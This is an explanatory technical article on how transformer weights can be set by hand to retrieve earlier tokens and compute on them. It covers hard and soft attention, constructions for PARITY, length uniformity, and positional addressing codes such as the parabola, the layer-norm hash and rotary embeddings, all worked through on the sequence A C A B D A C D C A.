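# How transformer weights can be set by hand to retrieve earlier tokens and compute on them

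## What an attention head and a feedforward network compute

A transformer is the type of neural network behind essentially all of today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The weights, which are large tables of numbers, determine what each layer does. Training normally sets them through many small adjustments over a large amount of text, but a person can also set them by hand. A construction is an explicit choice of weights together with a proof that the network then computes an intended function. Constructions are part of the study of expressivity, which is about what functions some setting of the weights can compute, whether or not training would find that setting.

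In many constructions, an attention head picks out one earlier token and copies information about it to the current position, where a feedforward network (FFN) computes something from it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses the sequence A C A B D A C D C A to illustrate a task in which the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token right after it. If the current token has not occurred before, the output is the token itself. At position 10, the current token is A. The most recent earlier A is at position 6 and is followed by C, so the output is C. The outputs for all ten positions are A C C B D B A A D C.

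### One layer, written out

The input step turns the token $t_i$ at position $i$ into a vector by adding two parts, a word embedding and a position embedding:

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(t_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

In constructions, the word embedding is often one-hot, so each symbol has its own coordinate. For example, A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The position embedding is included because nothing else in the basic architecture, apart from masking (below), depends on token order. The original transformer used sine and cosine waves for it. Theoretical work also uses simpler functions of the position $i$, such as $i$, $1/i$, $i/n$ (where $n$ is the length of the input) or $(-1)^i$.

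An attention head then applies three matrices to each vector, which yield a query, a key and a value. The query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ expresses what position $i$ needs, the key $k_j = W_K x_j$ is what a query can match at position $j$, and the value $v_j = W_V x_j$ is what position $j$ hands over. The attention score measures how well a query and a key match. It is their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's dimension:

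$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

The softmax function converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose a head uses only the four one-hot coordinates, with $W_K$ and $W_V$ equal to the identity matrix and $W_Q$ equal to twice the identity, which cancels the division by $\sqrt{4}$. At position 10 the query matches every A, so the scores are 1 at positions 1, 3, 6 and 10, and 0 at the other six. Softmax gives each A a weight of $e/(4e+6)$, about 0.161, and each other token about 0.059. The four A's together receive 64% of the weight, and the remaining 36% goes to tokens that do not match.

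Models that generate text add a causal mask, or future mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity when $j > i$, so later positions get exactly zero weight. At position 3 of the example, only A C A is visible. Some proofs use a strict mask, which also hides the current position.

A layer usually has several heads working in parallel. Textbook descriptions join their outputs end to end and multiply by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as letting each head use its own $W_O$ and adding up the results. The whole layer is then two additions:

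$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h a_i^{(h)}$$

$$x_i' = y_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The FFN, in the second line, multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias vector, applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to each coordinate, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second bias vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. Yes-or-no tasks need only one number, with a positive value meaning yes.

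Both lines add to the old vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at each position, called the residual stream, accumulates what each layer adds. Hand-built constructions typically reserve a set of coordinates, or slot, for each piece of information, and each layer writes only into coordinates that still hold zero. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a simple program that sets each of its variables once. In trained models, different pieces of information have to share space. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the FFNs up to that point contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

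Real transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$. Many constructions leave it out, but others depend on it. Software sets $\varepsilon$ slightly above zero for numerical stability, while some proofs require it to be exactly zero so that the division can magnify arbitrarily small differences.

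### Moving information and computing on it

Of these equations, only the attention formula sums over positions. The FFN applies the same function separately to each position's vector. Without attention, no number of FFN layers could solve the example task, because the vector at position 10 would contain only the letter A and the number 10. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of an attention head as moving information, and they separate it into two independent choices. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and where in the destination vector it ends up. Someone writing weights by hand can therefore design the selection and the copying separately.

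Attention is weak at computing on the tokens it retrieves. Once the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are fixed, a head can only average values and transform the average linearly, which is not enough to compute even the logical AND of two bits. An FFN can compute it easily. If bits $a$ and $b$ are in two coordinates of its input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. But both bits must already be at the same position, and only attention can bring them there.

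### Hard and soft attention

The 36% of the weight that went to other tokens in the example complicates proofs that a head retrieves exactly one token. Proofs therefore often replace softmax with hard attention, an idealised rule that gives weight only to the top-scoring positions. Its two main versions treat ties differently. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on either the leftmost or the rightmost of the tied positions. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them. Softmax attention, which real models use, is called soft attention.

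In the example, average-hard attention gives 1/4 to each of the four A's. Leftmost attention selects position 1. Rightmost attention selects position 10, the current token. Under a strict mask, which excludes the current token, it selects position 6, the A that the task calls for. Some older papers use "hard attention" to mean average-hard attention, and others use it to mean attention that selects a single position. Average-hard attention is also called "saturated attention".

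Hard attention is useful in proofs because it makes retrieval exact, so the next layer receives a clean copy and there are no errors to track. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) presents unique-hard attention as a stepping stone towards real transformers, and adds that trained models often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Dividing all scores by a small number, the temperature, brings softmax close to average-hard attention, although every visible position keeps some weight.

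The choice of idealisation affects the results. MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1s. An average-hard head with equal scores everywhere outputs the fraction of 1s, which then only has to be compared with one half. With unique-hard attention, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for all lengths. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reports that average-hard transformers are strictly more powerful than unique-hard ones if numbers have unlimited precision, but that at finite precision the comparison depends on whether unique-hard attention breaks ties to the left or the right.

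Average-hard attention can ignore a position completely but must weight the remaining positions equally, whereas softmax attention gives every position some weight but can vary the amounts, so neither is simply a stronger form of the other. For this reason, *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) warned against carrying results over from one to the other, and treated it as unknown whether either could simulate the other. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) later reported that softmax can simulate most variants of hard attention with the help of position embeddings or other techniques. A hard-attention proof can therefore usually be turned into a softmax proof by adding an error analysis.

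### Whether weights exist, how large they are, and whether training finds them

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not how large they must be or whether training would find them. These questions can have very different answers, as they do for PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

Suitable weights exist. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down a two-layer softmax transformer with nine-dimensional vectors that recognises PARITY at every length. They also ran it, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its confidence, however, is minimal. For an even $n$ (the number of bits plus one special token) and $k$ 1s, the final score is

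$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is any positive constant. The sign is always right. But with $c = 1$ and 99 bits, the network assigns a probability of about 0.50004 to the correct answer.

To compute PARITY confidently on longer inputs, a transformer needs either larger weights or layer normalization that magnifies small differences more strongly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a lower bound for this requirement that grows with the input length, and its experiments fit the bound. PARITY looked like other functions at length 5, but at lengths 10 to 20 it needed larger weights than they did for the same amount of magnification.

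Training does not find the solution. Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn PARITY, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments that failed on strings of just 2 to 50 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found a mechanism for this failure, which is that the training loss oscillates strongly near some of the key parameters. Small training steps presumably get little guidance there.

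Training can also fail simply because no suitable weights exist. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves this for PARITY with a single layer, whereas with two layers the obstacle is training. The proof is based on how many single-bit flips change the output for an average input of $n$ bits. For PARITY, all $n$ flips do. For any one-layer transformer, the number grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, so the transformer must fail once the input is long enough.

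The opposite mismatch occurs with FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) finds that almost all weight settings fail at such tasks on sufficiently long inputs, yet transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths. A network that succeeds at the lengths tested may therefore still fail on longer inputs.

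Some recent work tries to show directly that weights known to exist can also be learned. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) start from constructions for C-RASP, a small programming language of counting and comparison. They show that if a small transformer can run a program, a larger one with $L$ layers and width $d$ can learn it to error $\varepsilon$ from a number of examples proportional to $Ld/\varepsilon$. Counting parameters would suggest $Ld^2$ instead of $Ld$. But the learner in their theorem draws weights at random until a draw fits all the training examples, which is not how anyone trains a transformer. We therefore learn more from the bound about how common good weights are than about how ordinary training behaves.

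### Dependence on the length of the input

A construction is uniform if its weights stay the same for inputs of every length $n$. Without that requirement, one could use a different network for each length, and a large enough network can store all the answers for one fixed length in a table. Strobl and colleagues regard a position embedding that changes with $n$ as the mildest form of dependence on length, followed by weight values that change with $n$, and then by a number of weights that grows with $n$.

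Fixed weights are not enough to rule out cheating, however. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, prove a short lemma that shows why. Choose any function $f$ of the input length, and define a one-number position embedding by

$$p(1) = f(1), \qquad p(i) = i\,f(i) - (i-1)\,f(i-1)$$

A head whose query and key matrices are zero gives every position the same weight, so without a mask it outputs the average of $p(1), \ldots, p(n)$. The terms cancel and leave exactly $f(n)$. If $f$ begins 1, 0, 1, then $p$ begins 1, −1, 3, and the averages of its first one, two and three terms are 1, 0, 1.

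Let $f(n)$ be 1 if the $n$-th computer program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. No algorithm can compute this function, but a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can output it for every $n$ because its position embedding already contains the answers. Nobody could write that embedding down, so Yang and colleagues ask authors to state how hard it is to compute anything that depends on length. They prefer to require that, for inputs of up to $N$ tokens, the weights and position embeddings take time polynomial in $\log N$ to compute.

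The successive constructions for PARITY show what it takes to remove such assumptions:

| Construction | Layers | Attention | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | softmax | position embedding $i/n$, which changes with the input length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | softmax, no mask | position embedding independent of length, but with no bound on its growth |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | softmax, with or without a causal mask | position embedding independent of length, with polynomial growth |

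Another two-layer version from 2025 works with a causal mask and almost no position information, but it needs hard attention and layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$. The four-layer construction does not show whether two or three layers would be enough under the strictest of these conditions.

### From scattered proofs to a cookbook

The first constructions of this kind appeared around 2019, when Pérez and colleagues built an average-hard transformer for MAJORITY. By 2021 the same group had shown that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, if it may produce intermediate tokens before it answers. That year Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP later led to compilers that turn programs into weights. Others wrote constructions for nested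 brackets and for various systems of logic.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues instead started with small trained transformers and worked out what their weights were doing. In models with two attention layers, they found heads that solve the task from the running example, and named them induction heads.

By then the techniques were spread over many papers with different notations and assumptions about attention, masking, precision and position embeddings. In 2023, Strobl and colleagues published a survey that compares the results and lists the assumptions behind each. It records what researchers had proved and gives less space to how to write the weights. *The Transformer Cookbook*, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2025, explains how to write them. It collects the known techniques in a single notation, gives explicit matrices for each, and notes which FFN recipes are exact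 and which kinds of attention each retrieval recipe works with. Its recipe for A C A B D A C D C A uses two retrievals. First, every position fetches the token just before it. Then position 10 compares its own A with those fetched tokens, finds the most recent match at position 7, and copies the C there.

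## Giving every token an address that a query can match

To retrieve one token, a head needs queries and keys that score that token's position strictly higher than every other visible position. The gap, written $\gamma$, is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Any positive gap is enough for hard attention, but softmax needs a large one to concentrate on a single position. The gaps below are differences between plain dot products, because multiplying $W_Q$ by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ cancels the division in the score formula.

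Some keys can never score highest, whatever the query. Suppose the key at position $j$ is the number $j$. Each query is then a single number $q$, and the scores are $qj$. A positive $q$ selects the last visible position and a negative $q$ selects position 1, so no query can select position 7 of 10. The same problem arises in higher dimensions for any key that is a weighted average of other keys. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot be higher than all of them.

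One remedy is to give all keys the same length. Layer normalization does this by scaling every vector with $d$ coordinates to length $\sqrt{d}$, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. No point on a sphere is an average of other points on it, so each key can score highest for some query. A query equal to the key works, because its dot product with that key is larger than with any other key of the same length.

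### Selecting by position, content or recency

In the sequence A C A B D A C D C A, a head at position 10 could select a token by its absolute position (position 7), its relative position (three places back), its content (any A), or its content and recency together (the most recent earlier A). *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls heads that select by position "positional" and heads that select by content "symbolic".

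Content is easy to encode because the vocabulary is fixed. With four symbols, four one-hot coordinates are enough at every input length. But equal tokens have equal keys, so a query scores all four A's equally. Positions are all different, which avoids ties, but there is no limit to how many a code may have to distinguish.

Attention cannot always create these addresses by itself. *Unique Hard Attention* shows that without position embeddings, each layer of a unique-hard transformer can at most square the number of different vectors that can occur. With four symbols, there are 4 possible vectors before the first layer, at most 16 after it and at most 256 after the second, however long the input is. Most constructions therefore put some position information into the embedding.

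### One-hot and nearly orthogonal vectors

Suppose the vector at each position has three slots, which hold the address to fetch from, the position's own address, and a value $v$. An earlier layer or the position embedding has to fill in the address to fetch from. The head then only needs matrices that read one slot each:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

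The simplest code gives each of $N$ positions its own coordinate, so position 7 out of ten is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The score is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, so the gap is 1. The drawback is that two addresses and one value take $2N + 1$ coordinates, which is 21 for ten positions and about two million for a million. The matrices also grow with $N$, so the construction is not uniform.

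Much shorter vectors work if different addresses only have to be nearly orthogonal. Take $m$ coordinates and set each one to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ by a coin flip. The dot product of such a vector with itself is exactly 1. With another random vector, it is the average of $m$ random signs, which is usually close to 0. Yang and colleagues give a width that keeps all of these dot products between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 1/N^k$:

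$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln(2N) \right\rceil$$

For a million positions, $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$, the formula gives 2,786 coordinates instead of a million, and the gap is at least 3/4. For ten positions it still gives 576 coordinates, and it needs fewer than one-hot vectors only above about 1,500 positions. A table of random vectors also takes a lot of storage, but some algorithms generate suitable vectors as needed with very little memory.

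If a query only has to match one address, binary numbers are shorter still. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses them in one of its constructions. Twenty bits are enough for a million positions. With bits written as −1 and +1, equal addresses have a dot product of 20 and different ones at most 18. With 0 and 1, the query 0101 would match the key 1111 as well as it matches itself. Nearly orthogonal vectors are longer, but every wrong address scores close to zero. A query that is the sum of two addresses therefore matches both positions about equally well and the others very little, which helps in constructions that average over a few chosen positions.

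### Points on a circle

Two coordinates are enough if the addresses are points on a circle. Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, space $n$ addresses evenly around a circle of radius 1:

$$c_j = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{n}\right)$$

The slot matrices stay the same, with $I$ now the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so for target $t$ the score at position $j$ is $\cos(2\pi(t-j)/n)$. It equals 1 at the target. The next highest scores belong to the neighbours on either side, which are one step of $2\pi/n$ away, and the gap is therefore

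$$\gamma = 1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

The gap is 0.19 for ten positions and 0.00002 for a thousand. The paper uses only the looser bound that mismatched keys score at most $1 - 1/n^2$, which is enough to prove that the number of bits needed grows only like $\log n$. It also divides the scores by $\sqrt{2}$, which shrinks the gap by the same factor. Its addresses represent the keys of a key-value table as well as positions.

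The circle holds only $n$ addresses, so position $n+1$ would have the same address as position 1. This code therefore needs a maximum length fixed in advance, and a larger maximum makes the gap smaller. Its advantage is that addresses are easy to shift, because rotating $c_j$ back one step gives $c_{j-1}$. A rotation is a matrix, so $W_Q$ can turn a position's own address into a query for the previous position.

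### The layer-norm hash

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal encode a number $x$ by applying layer normalization to the vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$. With the definition of layer normalization that Yang and colleagues use, the result is

$$\mathrm{lh}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}}\,(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)$$

The two negated coordinates make the mean zero, so normalization only rescales the vector to length 2. RMS norm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, therefore works just as well. The slot matrices are again the same, except that $I$ is now the 4 × 4 identity.

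The hash ignores scale, which is useful because averaging heads produce fractions, not whole numbers. A head at position 10 can compute the fraction of visible tokens that are A's, say 0.4, but it cannot output the number 4. If 1/10 is also available, normalizing (0.4, 0.1, −0.4, −0.1) gives exactly $\mathrm{lh}(4)$. Position 10 can then fetch the token at position 4 without the network ever computing the number 4.

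The fraction $1/i$ can come from the position embedding, or the network can compute it from the alternating code $(-1)^i$ by marking the first position. A causally masked head with zero queries and keys averages $-(-1)^j$ over the visible positions. The averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on, never exceeding 1/3 after position 1. If $c$ is the average at a position, the FFN output $\tfrac{3}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - \tfrac{1}{3})$ is 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. Averaging this marker in the next layer gives $1/i$ at position $i$.

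The price of the hash is its gap. For a target $q$ and another position $k$, the dot product is

$$\mathrm{lh}(q)\cdot \mathrm{lh}(k) = 4\,\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $(q, 1)$ and $(k, 1)$. Li and colleagues note that one minus its square is

$$\frac{(q-k)^2}{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}$$

For neighbouring positions this is about $1/q^4$. A cosine whose square is $1 - \delta$ is about $1 - \delta/2$ when $\delta$ is small, so the gap is about $4 \cdot 1/(2q^4) = 2/q^4$. Some papers scale the hash to length 1, which makes the gap a quarter as large.

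At position 7 the gap is 0.0006, and at position 100 it is about 0.00000002, which is less than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers the size of the values being compared. The gap shrinks because the hash stores only the direction of $(x, 1)$. The angle of this direction from the vertical is 45° for position 1, 81.9° for position 7 and 82.9° for position 8, and it never reaches 90°. Unlike evenly spaced points on a circle, the code never runs out of addresses, but later addresses are closer and closer together.

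The hash also requires the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalization to be zero, because otherwise the result would depend on scale. Standard layer normalization acts on the whole residual stream, so the contents of other slots would change the length of the address. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues zero out the other slots with a matrix inserted before the normalization. Li and colleagues observe that some newer architectures do not need this matrix, because they normalize what each layer writes.

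Simple arithmetic also works on hashed addresses. If the first two coordinates of $\mathrm{lh}(x)$ are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then $x = s_1/s_2$. Li and colleagues therefore compute the hash of $ax + b$, for constants $a$ and $b$, by normalizing a vector whose entries are $as_1 + bs_2$, $s_2$, and their negatives, in that order. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, this converts a position's address into the address of the position before it.

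### The parabola

The parabola code, which Yang and colleagues credit to Barceló and colleagues, keeps the gap at 1 for every input length and uses only two coordinates. The position embedding contains $j$ and $j^2$. For a target $t$, the query and the keys are

$$q = (t,\ 1), \qquad k_j = (2j,\ -j^2)$$

If the vector at each position is $(t, 1, j, j^2, v)$, the matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

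(*The Transformer Cookbook* prints the second row of $W_Q$ twice, which would give the query three coordinates and the keys only two.) Adding and subtracting $t^2$ shows why the target scores highest:

$$q \cdot k_j = 2tj - j^2 = t^2 - (t^2 - 2tj + j^2) = t^2 - (j-t)^2$$

The first term is the same for all positions, and the second subtracts the squared distance to the target, so the target scores $t^2$ and its neighbours score $t^2 - 1$.

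Suppose position 10 is to fetch the token at position 7. The scores are $14j - j^2$, which gives the following values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Score | 13 | 24 | 33 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 45 | 40 |

Hard attention selects position 7 and retrieves the C. Using $j$ alone as the key failed at the start of this section because all the keys were on a straight line. Adding the coordinate $-j^2$ bends the line into a parabola, and no point of a parabola is an average of other points on it.

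The drawback is that $j^2$ quickly becomes too large to store exactly. At position 1,000,000, it is a trillion. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to $4{,}096^2$, so beyond position 4,096 the scores of the target and its neighbours may round to the same value. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the limit is 256, so $j^2$ can be inexact from position 17 on.

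Scaling down is of limited help. If only $t/i$ and $1/i$ are available at position $i$, the query $(t/i, 1/i)$ still selects the right position, but the gap between the highest score and the next highest is only $1/i$. Keys can also share a common factor such as $1/n$, but they cannot each have their own. Dividing each key by its own $j$ would change the score to $2t - j$, which is highest at position 1 whatever the target is.

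### What the five codes cost

The table compares the codes for up to $N$ positions, with values for a million positions in brackets. The figures for nearly orthogonal vectors assume $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$.

| Code | Coordinates per address | Smallest gap | Largest number in a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $N$ (1,000,000) | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly orthogonal | order $\log N$ (2,786) | at least 3/4 | $1/\sqrt{m}$ (0.02) |
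| Circle | 2 | about $20/N^2$ ($2 \times 10^{-11}$) | 1 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | about $2/N^4$ ($2 \times 10^{-24}$) | below $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Parabola | 2 | 1 | $N^2$ ($10^{12}$) |

The gap should be judged relative to the size of the numbers, because multiplying the queries by a constant multiplies the gap by the same constant. Dividing the parabola's scores by $N^2$ would leave a gap of $1/N^2$, which is of the same order as the circle's. The two codes therefore give roughly the same gap for numbers of a given size, and the parabola's gap is larger in the table only because its numbers are larger. The hash has a much smaller gap than either, but it needs no maximum length and works with fractions.

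### Fetching the previous token

Many constructions, including the recipe for the running example, need a head that fetches the previous token. There are at least three ways to build one.

With the parabola code, the target is $t = i - 1$. If the vector at position $i$ is $(1, i, i^2, v)$, the query is a linear function of it:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

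At position 10 the query is (9, 1), and the scores at positions 8, 9 and 10 are 80, 81 and 80.

Yang and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids large numbers. It uses the alternating code $(-1)^i$, two heads, a causal mask and rightmost unique-hard attention. The first head gives position $j$ the score $(-1)^j$, which is highest at even positions, so it selects the last visible even position. The second uses the score $-(-1)^j$ and selects the last visible odd position. At position 10, the first head selects position 10 and the second selects position 9. At position 7, they select positions 6 and 7, respectively.

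One of the heads therefore always retrieves the previous token, and an FFN can pick the right result. Let $p$ be 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones, and let $x$ and $y$ be the values from the "odd" and "even" heads. If both values are between 0 and 1, the FFN computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + p - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - p)$$

For $p = 1$ this equals $x$, and for $p = 0$ it equals $y$.

A strict mask makes the task easier still, because the previous token is then the last one visible. With a position embedding of $i/n$, a head that gives position $j$ a score of $j/n$ selects the previous token, with a gap of $1/n$ over the next-highest score. Rightmost unique-hard attention needs no position embedding. If all queries and keys are zero, all scores tie, and the head selects the last visible position. But standard language models do not use strict masks.

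Position 1 has no previous token, so each version must handle it separately. The head at that position can retrieve only from position 1 itself under a causal mask, and has no positions to retrieve from under a strict mask. An FFN can use the first-position marker to replace whatever the head retrieves there with zero or a special value.

### Breaking ties towards the first or last match

When a head selects by content, several positions may tie for the highest score, and only unique-hard attention has a built-in rule for choosing one. For the other kinds of attention, Yang and colleagues add one coordinate to the queries and keys that slightly favours later positions:

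$$\hat{q}_i = (q_i,\ \gamma), \qquad \hat{k}_j = (k_j,\ -1/j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the original gap between matches and non-matches. Using $+1/j$ instead favours the first match.

If a head at position 10 scores every A as 1 and every other token as 0, then $\gamma = 1$. With the extra term, the A's at positions 1, 3, 6 and 10 score 0, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.9, and every other token has a negative score. Position 10 scores highest under a causal mask, and position 6 under a strict causal mask. With $+1/j$ instead, the A at position 1 scores highest, at 2.

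The factor must not exceed $\gamma$, or recency can outweigh content. With a factor of 2 in this example, the A at position 1 would score −1 and the C at position 9 would score −0.22, so the head would fetch the C if there were no other A's. A factor of $\gamma$ can never cause this, because $-1/j$ varies by less than 1 over all positions.

Breaking ties this way makes the gap much smaller. If tokens $j$ and $j+1$ both match, their scores differ by only $\gamma/(j(j+1))$. Using $j/n$ instead separates them by $\gamma/n$, which is larger for matches late in the input, but this requires the total length $n$. That length is not available to a model that generates text while it is still processing tokens.

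### Rotary position encodings

The parabola and the alternating code store position information in the residual stream. Most current language models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto scheme. RoPE changes the queries and keys just before the head computes their dot products, and adds nothing to the residual stream.

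RoPE splits the $d$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs, and treats each pair as a point in the plane. At position $i$, it rotates pair number $r$ by an angle of $i\,g_r$, where

$$g_r = b^{-2(r-1)/d}$$

and the base $b$ was originally 10,000. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57°) per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so only the difference between the two rotations matters. If $\rho(\alpha)$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, the score before scaling is

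$$s_{ij} = \sum_r q_i^{(r)} \cdot \rho\big((j-i)\,g_r\big)\,k_j^{(r)}$$

Apart from the contents of the query and key, the score thus depends only on the distance between the two positions.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show how to build a previous-token head from this. Consider a single pair with speed $g$. Give every position the same query $\psi$, and the same key $\rho(g)\psi$, which is the query rotated forward by one step. One way to do this is to let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ read only a coordinate that is 1 at every position, so that the tokens play no role. The score is then

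$$s_{ij} = \|\psi\|^2 \cos\big((j - i + 1)\,g\big)$$

The score is highest at $j = i - 1$, where the angle is zero. Rotating the key forward by three steps instead would make position 10 fetch from position 7, and any other fixed distance works the same way.

With $g = 1$ and a query of length 1, position 10 gives position 9 a score of 1 and positions 8 and 10 a score of 0.54. The next highest score is 0.96, at position 3, which is six tokens from the target, because six radians is almost a full turn. Longer inputs can have smaller gaps. Since 44 radians is very nearly seven full turns, a token 44 places from the target scores only 0.00016 less than the target, and one 710 places away scores about two billionths less. A second pair helps because another token then scores nearly as high only if its angle from the target is close to a whole number of turns in both pairs. With a second pair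 of equal weight that turns by 0.01 radian per token, the gap stays above 0.002 for all distances up to 710.

Longer queries and keys increase the gap, and Barbero and colleagues prove that for any fixed maximum length, the weight on the previous token can come as close to 1 as desired. Jerad and colleagues consider numbers with fixed precision, where softmax rounds a weight to exactly zero once its score is far enough below the highest one. They define the head's certified range as the longest input for which the scores of all wrong positions are that far below the highest. The head retrieves exactly one token up to that length, but this isn't guaranteed for longer inputs, because some multiples of 1 radian come ever closer to full turns as the input grows. For any chosen length, however, some combination of angle, scale and precision gives a sufficient range.

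Without position information, a single softmax head cannot reliably pick out the previous token. In the running example, a previous-token head at position 4 would have to attend to the A at position 3. The A at position 1 has the same key, so the two get equal weight, and neither can get more than half. Barbero and colleagues prove this in general, using a start token followed by the same token twice. Their proof applies to a head working alone. Earlier layers can work out some position information from the causal mask, so the two A's may have different keys in later layers.

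Trained models contain heads much like the constructed one. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current one. Both rely mainly on the fastest-turning pairs. A slow pair would help little, because a turn of 1/10,000 of a radian lowers a cosine by only five billionths.

For the same reason, slow pairs are useful for selecting by content, where distance should not matter. Most of the length of Gemma's queries and keys is in these pairs. But with a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, so a query that matches a key at close range can point the opposite way from it at a longer distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair cannot reliably select by content if the input is long enough.

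They therefore tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in 2-billion-parameter models with a context of 8,000 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and barely changed on a second dataset. The improvements are small, but they suggest that models can do without the slowest rotations at this length.

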